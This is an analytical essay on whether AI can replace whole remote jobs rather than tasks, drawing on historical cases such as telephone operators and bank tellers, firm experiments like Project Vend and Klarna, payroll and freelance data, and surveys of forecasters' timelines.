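The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of interpreters and translators to grow by 2 percent between 2025 and 2035. It argues that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. But one of its reasons for expecting growth is the increasing use of video calls with sign language interpreters, which doesn't apply to translators, and growth in interpreting could hide a continuing decline in translation. The bureau's 2016 forecast for the occupation also now looks too high.

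### What protected each occupation, and for how long

| Occupation | Growing demand | Tasks beyond the machine | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | More branches, each with some tellers | Selling services and solving unusual problems | Looser rules allowed more branches | Jobs lasted about 35 years after the first ATMs, then fell sharply |
| Radiologists | More scans per patient | Many diagnoses, and work with other doctors | A physician must sign most readings | Still growing ten years after Hinton's prediction |
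| Translators | More translation, much of it without a translator | Interpreting, and difficult or sensitive texts | Most states require certification for court interpreters | Growth slowed after 2010, and jobs have fallen since 2023 |

Growing demand protects workers only if the extra work takes some of their time. Each new bank branch needed tellers, and each additional scan still needs a radiologist, partly because of the law. But translating another web page may not require a person. This protection can also end suddenly, as it did for tellers when customers stopped needing branches.

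Demand and the law protect the benefits analyst's job less than they protect radiologists' jobs, because the 400-person firm needs only one set of health plans and a manager signs the federal filing. If the analyst's position survived, it would be mainly because AI couldn't do some of the work.

### The objection that these examples are survivors

People often cite tellers and radiologists because these occupations survived technology that seemed likely to eliminate them. Choosing examples this way makes replacement look rarer than it is. Examples can also become outdated. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) reported that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had been growing by 2 percent a year since 2000, and suggested that the ATM's effect on jobs might be more typical than exceptional. About a third of teller jobs disappeared over the next nine years.

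Telephone operators are a clear counterexample. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 they made up about 2 percent of working women in the United States. Mechanical switching let callers connect local calls themselves by turning a dial. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the change in nearly 3,000 cities. After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

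Compared with similar women in other cities, experienced operators were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who entered the workforce afterward were as likely to find work as earlier entrants had been, often as secretaries or in restaurants. The end of an occupation can therefore harm the people in it without reducing employment in the long run.

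Telephone operators kept some tasks that required more training and experience, including long-distance calls, directory information and emergencies, but these did not preserve many jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 46,420 operators in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, 14,890 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, and only 4,600 by about 2023.

Typesetters lost their work to graphic designers. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let designers lay out finished pages themselves instead of sending sketches to a typesetter and waiting for corrections. Bessen reports that employment fell for typesetters and rose for designers. The software could displace typesetters without doing their whole job because designers could do the rest.

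A fairer test would start from a full list of occupations. Bessen followed the 271 in the 1950 census and found that by 2010 only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Using the full list avoids choosing convenient examples, but complete disappearance is an extreme standard. Telephone operators count as survivors, and so would tellers if only a few thousand remained.

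Researchers can also choose the occupations before they know what will happen. In 2013, Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants and bank loan officers. Bessen noted in 2016 that none had yet been fully automated. This suggests that people overestimate how easily machines can take over whole jobs, although three years was a short time to judge by.

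### Has any earlier technology been like a drop-in remote worker?

Mechanical switching is the closest precedent in purpose, because the telephone company AT&T wanted machines to do nearly all of a local operator's work without supervision. But it spread very slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace it from its invention in 1889 to AT&T's first dial telephones in 1919 and its last manual exchange in 1978.

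Connecting calls was a narrow task, but almost everything else AT&T did depended on it, including prices, billing and equipment. Before automating a city's calls, the company had to distribute new telephones, renumber its customers and print new directories. The preparation usually took two or three years, although the final changeover took only minutes. Automation saved much less money in small towns, so many of them waited decades.

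Machine translation is a closer precedent for remote work because its input and output are both digital files, but it does only one kind of task. ATMs and radiology models are even narrower. An ATM could not learn to sell mortgages, and a model that detects pneumonia can't discuss a patient with a surgeon. People kept the remaining tasks because the machines couldn't learn them.

An AI system that could do remote work in general might also take over the remaining tasks, along with other jobs that displaced workers could otherwise move into. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work as typists and secretaries, but a system that could do the benefits analyst's whole job could probably do much of a typist's or secretary's work too.

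In one way, offshoring is a closer comparison to replacing whole remote employees than any of these machines. Digital communication let firms move some entire jobs at once to cheaper workers abroad. But the new workers were still people, who could learn from colleagues and answer for mistakes. Offshoring therefore shows that some remote jobs can move to a distant worker, but not that software can fill them.

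Oks doubts that putting AI into existing jobs will displace many people. He expects much larger effects when firms organize their work around AI, just as mobile banking removed the need for many branches. He thinks firms might eventually run without any people. AT&T's experience partly supports this view, since mechanical switching became worthwhile only after the company adapted both the technology and its business.

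But AI agents may need less reorganization than mechanical switches did. AT&T had to give its customers new telephones, while the 400-person firm could give an agent access to its existing email, files and payroll system. The agent might also help redesign the work. The 89 years that mechanical switching took are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI could replace remote employees. The firm could still face AT&T's main difficulty, because the analyst's work also affects payroll, finance and the insurers.

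## What firms and labor markets show so far

Headlines about AI and jobs often lump together three outcomes. A firm may dismiss someone because an AI system has taken over their job, hire fewer people because each one gets more done, or keep its staff and change what they do. Suppose the 400-person firm had two benefits analysts. If it dismissed one and an AI system took over that job, AI would have replaced an employee. If one left and the other absorbed the work with AI's help, the firm would have one fewer job, but a person would still do the work. If both stayed and spent the time they saved on the firm's travel policy, their jobs would have changed.

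### Inside an AI company

If AI is replacing remote employees, AI companies are a likely place to see it, because they have the newest models and much of their work is programming. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024. Both figures come from the company's filing to go public, which 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) summarizes.

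Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, a measure it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision. Anthropic describes about 90 percent of its research and development as "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts of the work under close human direction.

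The share of code Claude writes differs from the share of research it leads partly because writing something is different from leading it. If an engineer chooses a feature, corrects three of Claude's drafts and approves the fourth, Claude has written all the code but led very little. The two figures also cover different kinds of work, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates into engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. A researcher who spends a week deciding which experiment to run may add no code. The 26 percent research figure is also less certain than the code figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

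Faster coding has moved the delay to other parts of the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If writing code took 40 percent of a project's time and became 45 times as fast, the whole project would be only about 1.6 times as fast:

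1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/45) ≈ 1.64

The 40 percent is invented, but an outside assessment also found much less acceleration than the growth in code might suggest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the change to AI. This estimate is only roughly comparable with the growth in code, because the two figures have different starting dates and more code does not always mean more progress. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

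Anthropic kept hiring while Claude took over the coding. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many of the new employees were engineers. Annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the twelve months to September. A company growing more slowly might have needed fewer people, so Anthropic's hiring is weak evidence about what AI will do to programming jobs elsewhere.

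The clearest change is in what the engineers do. In a study of its own developers, Anthropic found that they were doing more work outside their specialties and taking on tasks they had previously neglected. Some worried about losing the technical skill they need to supervise Claude, and some collaborated less with colleagues than before. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August, Huamani reports, but people still supervised them. By the strict standard, then, the agents have changed the engineers' jobs but have not replaced the engineers.

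### A shop, a help desk and a call center

A few firms have given AI something closer to a whole job. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over chat, while people restocked the shelves.

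The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. Almost all of them were staff, and when someone questioned the staff discount, Claude announced it would end discounts, then resumed them within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run such a business.

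Anthropic then tried again with newer models, better records of customers and costs, and a second AI agent as chief executive. It reported in December 2025 that the shop had mostly stopped losing money. The AI chief executive helped less than a rule that made Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive approved customers' requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

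These models are now old, and a shop that sells snacks to the staff of Claude's developer can tolerate many mistakes. But the project tested whether Claude could run a shop for weeks and decide for itself what needed doing, which most benchmarks don't test. The improvement suggests that better tools and procedures can fix some failures that look like poor judgment.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure was an estimate of workload, not a count of dismissals, and many of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

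Klarna, often cited as a firm that tried to replace its staff with AI and failed, kept its AI assistant and later in 2025 estimated that it did the work of 853 agents. The company had cut human service too far, but AI still handled a large volume of routine questions. Customer service at Klarna therefore seems to be a fairly weak bundle, in which a firm can separate easy questions from hard ones at an acceptable cost.

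Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut jobs based on what it expected an AI voice system to do, then fully reversed the decision. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing the system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, acknowledged that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them.

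These cases can't show how often such attempts succeed. A bank that reverses a layoff gets more attention than one that quietly replaces a worker with software, and a firm may never announce that its AI system does poor work.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American companies announce and the reasons they give. Companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026).

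Companies have attributed a substantial number of job cuts to AI, but these are a small share of all job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts well over a million layoffs and discharges in the United States in an ordinary month. The true number of AI-related cuts could be higher, since the AI figure includes only cuts at companies that name AI as a reason. It could also be lower, since a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient.

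Even when a firm honestly attributes job cuts to AI, its announcement doesn't show whether an AI system or the remaining staff took over the work. The firm might also have cut the jobs to pay for AI equipment. CAIS's dashboard estimates the wages lost to these cuts, but it leaves out new jobs that AI creates and people who find other work.

### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll records show changes in employment whether or not an employer explains them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations the researchers could identify. The researchers sorted more than 730 occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then compared how employment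 grew:

| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% a year | +1.1% a year |
| Ages 22 to 25 | +2.0% a year | −3.8% a year |

Among workers of all ages, employment has kept growing even in the most exposed occupations. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25. At these rates, employment of these young workers would have grown by about 7 percent in the least exposed occupations between November 2022 and April 2026, and fallen by about 12 percent in the most exposed. Declines were especially large among young software developers and customer service workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

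The researchers also compared employment with how people in each occupation use Claude. Young workers did worse in occupations where a larger share of that use was delegating whole tasks. Their employment had no clear relationship with the share in which people worked on a task together with Claude. This is some evidence that delegation matters more for jobs than exposure alone. But it is a correlation, and occupations whose tasks are easy to delegate to AI may also be easy to send abroad or to cut when money is tight.

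The sample also leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years, so it misses jobs at new companies. It doesn't represent the whole American workforce, or even all of ADP's customers.

The results also do not show that firms dismissed young workers. Everyone ages out of the 22-to-25 group within four years, so a firm that stopped hiring graduates would end up with no one in the group even if it dismissed nobody. Reduced hiring would therefore produce such a decline, although dismissals could contribute.

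The Stanford project extends a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that the pattern remained after they accounted for interest rates and remote work and when they excluded the technology industry. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also describes a study in which Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms that adopted AI with those that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters, while senior employment changed little. The adopters also increasingly left tasks exposed to AI out of junior job advertisements, so some of the remaining junior jobs changed too.

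### Hiring that did not happen

A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* in November 2026, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

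The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. AI is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, because white-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had reorganized any work around it. Interest rates had risen quickly over the previous year, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they later wanted. AI could have become the main cause since then, but the gap alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

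The Burning Glass study finds that white-collar jobs are disappearing, while the Stanford data show that the most exposed occupations are growing. These findings may not conflict, because they cover different groups. White-collar work isn't the same as exposed work, and the Stanford sample includes only firms that stayed in business for all five years.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The strongest evidence against a large early effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about AI to official records of pay and hours for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of these occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents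 could do long assignments, so the result may not apply to current systems.

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the 2026 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study complicates the American results. It found the same decline among young workers in AI-exposed Danish occupations, but the decline was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI use at these firms had caused the decline, the firms that encouraged it should have hired fewer young people than the others. One possible reply is that staff use AI whether or not their employer encourages it.

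Remote work may also explain part of the pattern. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the share of hires going to junior workers had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could account for this. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and firms may prefer not to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found that the decline persists after accounting for remote work, and researchers haven't resolved the disagreement.

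The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment across the American workforce. It used a monthly household survey, which covers the country better than ADP's records but includes far fewer workers in any one occupation and age group. The survey could therefore miss a decline among young programmers, but it is good evidence that AI had not yet eliminated a large share of exposed jobs.

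### How clients regroup freelance work

Freelance markets can change faster than employment because a client can reorganize the work with each new project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations but about 1.3 percent of the postings. Video and animation accounted for about 1 percent of conversations and 10 percent of postings.

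Chin and colleagues then looked at how 63 categories of freelance work changed between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 of them, the results fit the idea that people use ChatGPT instead of hiring someone. These categories either lost share of postings and were relatively common in ChatGPT use, or gained share and were relatively uncommon there. If ChatGPT use and changes in share were unrelated, about half of the 63 would fit. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Employment among translators has also fallen recently.

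The remaining 20 categories didn't fit, so substitution is only part of the explanation. The analysis also uses each category's share of postings in a marketplace where total postings were falling. A category could gain share while clients posted fewer projects in it, and the shares can't show how much of the overall fall AI caused.

The study's main subject is how clients combine tasks. It compares ordinary postings with "AI-related" ones, which ask for AI skills or tools or for someone to improve AI's output:

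| Measure | AI-related postings compared with others |
|---|---|
| Tasks per posting | 3.35, compared with 3.19 |
| Pairs of tasks that clients rarely combined before generative AI | 8.4% of pairs, compared with 2.4% |
| Fixed-price budget | About 52% higher |
| Hourly rate offered | About 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | About 41% higher |

The last three comparisons adjust for the category of work and the month. Together they suggest that clients are buying larger projects without paying much more per hour. One posting might ask for AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics. The unusual combinations mostly involve familiar work, since both tasks had been common separately in 98.6 percent of the rare pairs.

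This is direct evidence that clients who want AI-related work are changing which tasks they group into a freelance project, as theories of task bundles predict. The study compares different postings instead of following the same clients over time, so it doesn't show that AI made a particular client's projects larger. Clients who ask for AI skills may always have had bigger projects. OpenAI and Upwork, whose researchers wrote the study, would also benefit if AI increased the demand for freelancers. Chin and colleagues cite an independent study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in more exposed categories lost both work and income after generative AI appeared.

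### Which outcomes the data can tell apart

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff announcements | A firm dismissed people and gave AI as a reason | Whether AI or the remaining staff took over the work |
| Stanford's payroll data | Employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations | How much came from dismissals, and how much from AI |
| The Burning Glass study | Most of the shortfall comes from people whom firms didn't hire | Why firms didn't hire them |
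| Upwork postings | Which tasks clients combine in a project | Whether clients who stopped posting now use AI |
| A firm's account of its own AI system | What the system did and who supervised it | How often other firms would get the same result |

The evidence therefore distinguishes dismissals from reduced hiring better than it shows who or what does the work afterward. Suppose the 400-person firm's only benefits analyst resigns and the firm doesn't hire a successor. Payroll data would show one fewer job, and layoff counts would not include it. An AI system might now do the whole job, or the payroll manager might do it with AI's help. To find out which, researchers would have to record who or what did each task a year after the analyst left, and how much of the AI's work a person still checked.

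## Why forecasts about tasks and forecasts about jobs give different dates

Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs differ by decades. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it depends on whether forecasters are predicting when AI will be able to do tasks or whole jobs.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The clearest example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences.

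Some respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered one about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which exists when unaided machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

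Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 1,714 answers about tasks gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 774 answers about occupations gave a 50 percent chance of FAOL by 2116. Two earlier surveys had found similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
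|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is puzzling because, if an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group was far more skeptical about AI by chance.

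### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war to halt research might therefore have given a later date for FAOL. But this could explain the 69-year gap only if many respondents expected a disruption lasting decades.

The questions asked beforehand probably mattered more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL. The HLMI group had considered a few tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of becoming feasible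 within ten years. Someone who has just thought about essays and laundry may forget that machines can't do *every* task until they can do the hardest one.

Some respondents may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. A reader on the blog Astral Codex Ten made the same mistake in responding to an estimate that there was a 25 percent chance by 2027 of AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". The estimate was about what AI could do, not how quickly firms would adopt it, but the reader argued that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet.

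Respondents may also have thought a job was more than a set of tasks. People often use "task" for something narrow with clear instructions, but a surgeon or a benefits analyst also has to deal with problems that nobody has defined. If so, the researchers rejected the inference from "AI can do each task" to "AI can replace the employee". Or they may have pictured tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work, which would make the gap between the forecasts largely irrelevant to remote jobs.

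Grace and colleagues conclude, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They write that if the two questions describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers, but that respondents may have seen the questions as less closely connected. Researchers could investigate the gap by asking the same people both questions, or by asking about the four occupations before the HLMI question.

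The size of the gap is also less certain than it looks from the dates. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them any date as late as 2116 comes from extending a curve fitted to their answers. Fitting the curves also means assuming that full automation will happen eventually, which some respondents may doubt. The dates at the 10 percent level need less extrapolation, and there the gap is only ten years, from 2027 for HLMI to 2037 for FAOL.

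Even small changes in a question's format can have large effects. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

### An out-of-date record of opinion

These dates reflect what researchers thought in October 2023, when their opinions were already changing quickly. The date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, though it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

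Respondents also misjudged which tasks would be hardest. They expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, later than HLMI. AI has since solved one, but the AI researcher Ege Erdil doesn't expect robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

Forecasts have also moved earlier recently. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters' dates over time, and everyone on its chart who revised their date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one.

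### When different dates are all correct

Forecasts about tasks and jobs can also differ without any framing effect. Suppose all work consists of 100 equally important tasks. AI learns the first 95 at an even pace from the start of 2025 to the end of 2044, and the last five in 2050, 2055, 2060, 2065 and 2070. There are 1,000 jobs, each made up of ten of these tasks chosen at random.

| Milestone | Year |
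|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 2035 |
| AI can do 90 percent of the tasks | 2043 |
| AI can do every task in half of the jobs | 2044 |
| AI can do at least 90 percent of the tasks in every job | 2065 |
| AI can do every task, and therefore every job | 2070 |

Five forecasters could agree completely about the future of AI and still each give a different one of these dates. For example, a forecast that AI will do "half of all work" by 2035 is compatible with a forecast that it won't do all work until 2070.

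Jobs are fully automated later than individual tasks because AI must be able to do every task in a job. If each job consists of ten tasks drawn at random from 100, an AI that can do half of the tasks has only about a one in a thousand chance of being able to do all ten in a particular job (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Half of the jobs become fully automatable only when AI can do 94 of the 100 tasks.

The word "every" also makes a large difference. AI can do 90 percent of all tasks in 2043. But a few jobs include both of the last two tasks to be automated, so until 2065 AI can do at most eight of the ten tasks in those jobs.

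However, this arithmetic can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Both definitions require AI to do everything, and in the example AI becomes able to do every task and every job in the same year. A gap would appear only if jobs also required something outside the 100 tasks, such as taking responsibility for mistakes.

### Most tasks in every office occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 about a version of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) that is limited to non-physical work. Such a system would have to meet all of these conditions:

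- It is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance.
- It does so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in an occupation.
- It does so in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

In some ways this is a lower standard than replacing an employee. If the tasks count equally, a system could meet it by doing nine of the benefits analyst's ten listed tasks and leaving the tenth to a person. It could also meet the standard while costing about $390,000 a year, five times the median pay of a benefits specialist, which the 400-person firm would never spend. In other ways the standard is higher. Most employees keep their jobs without performing at the 90th percentile, and an AI system could replace the analyst without being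 able to work in any other occupation.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

The 2050 date is the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, assuming it arrives this century. They see a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and it would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate because it combines median answers to separate questions.

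The same panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower question about tasks. Experts expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person at least eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. The experts' two dates are 20 years apart but consistent, because a system could do a programmer's day-long assignments and still be worse than a good lawyer at much of the lawyer's work.

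Surveys of the public and of Anthropic's staff show a similar difference. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, 91 percent expect the discovery and just over half expect AI to be able to do that much of their work. People may see difficulties in their own jobs that outsiders miss, or they may overestimate how hard they are to replace. Both predictions could also come true, because AI could make a Nobel-level discovery and still be unable to do most of a benefits analyst's work.

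### When a company would rather keep AI than its programmers

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast a milestone they call the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A company could reach this milestone and still need its engineers. Suppose the engineers alone would produce one unit of software a month, AI alone would produce three, and together they produce ten. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone, but dismissing the engineers would cut its output from ten units to three.

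In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028. Lifland's was later, mainly because the two disagreed about how capable an Automated Coder has to be. In a discussion of the update on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland explained how changing the assumptions in their forecasting model moved the date:

| Assumptions | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| The same, but with Lifland's estimate of how fast AI is improving | October 2028 |
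| The same, but also with Lifland's estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs | December 2029 |

Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of one year of human work, and Lifland thought it would need 125 years. They disagreed about how reliable the coder must be and how to count the length of work that many people do in parallel. Their disagreement accounts for 14 of the 18 months between the first and last dates, so even forecasters who use the same definition can disagree about what would satisfy it.

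Partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, the AI Futures Project added other methods in a later update. The one it prefers uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In a simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remaining time is then:

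log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that making programmers faster is different from not needing them, since any speed-up multiplied by zero programmers is zero. One of the forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding and will eventually do all of it, so the speed-up reasonably indicates how close AI is to working alone.

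That is true if the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the trend suggests. In the 100-task example, someone who extrapolated from the first 95 tasks would expect AI to finish in early 2046, which is 24 years too early. Three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but all three extrapolate from past trends and could miss the same difficult final tasks.

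The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the project, gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

### Patel and Erdil on AI that can do everything

In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast compares AI with the best experts rather than ordinary employees. The forecast is consistent with his complaint that GPT-6 can't edit his videos, because he expects automated AI research to give later systems the abilities it lacks.

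Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for "full automation". That phrase can mean different things. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed when a drop-in remote worker would arrive. Besiroglu said the answer depended on whether the worker had to do most of what people can do remotely or "literally everything", which is what Erdil meant.

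The ten years between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 do not measure how much they disagree. Erdil is better compared with Kokotajlo, because in November 2026 both gave probabilities for the same event. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving so quickly with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data. Their disagreement is about how AI will progress, so a clearer definition would not remove it.

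Forecasts can differ even when they use the same label. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the median forecaster expected "HLMI" by 2030, 17 years before the date in the 2023 survey. But in this survey, HLMI meant AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, so it could arrive without any progress in robotics. The two surveys also had different respondents. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters in the survey with the 2030 median who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on AI progress in 2025 as those who expected it later. Accuracy over one year therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term dates.

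FutureSearch put 15 forecasts on one chart of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that this definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. The chart is more useful for seeing how each forecaster's date changed than for comparing forecasters.

### What a forecast question has to state

To ask a question that different people will understand in the same way, someone has to make at least these choices:

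1. **Unit:** whether AI has to do tasks, occupations or positions at particular firms.
2. **Share:** how many of them it has to do. In the 100-task example, requiring all the tasks instead of 90 percent moves the date from 2043 to 2070.
3. **Human comparison:** whether it has to match an average employee, a very good one or the best expert.
4. **Cost:** whether it has to be cheaper than a person or may cost several times as much.
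5. **Onboarding:** how long it may spend learning about the organization, and what help it may have.
6. **Supervision:** how much time people may spend checking or correcting its work.
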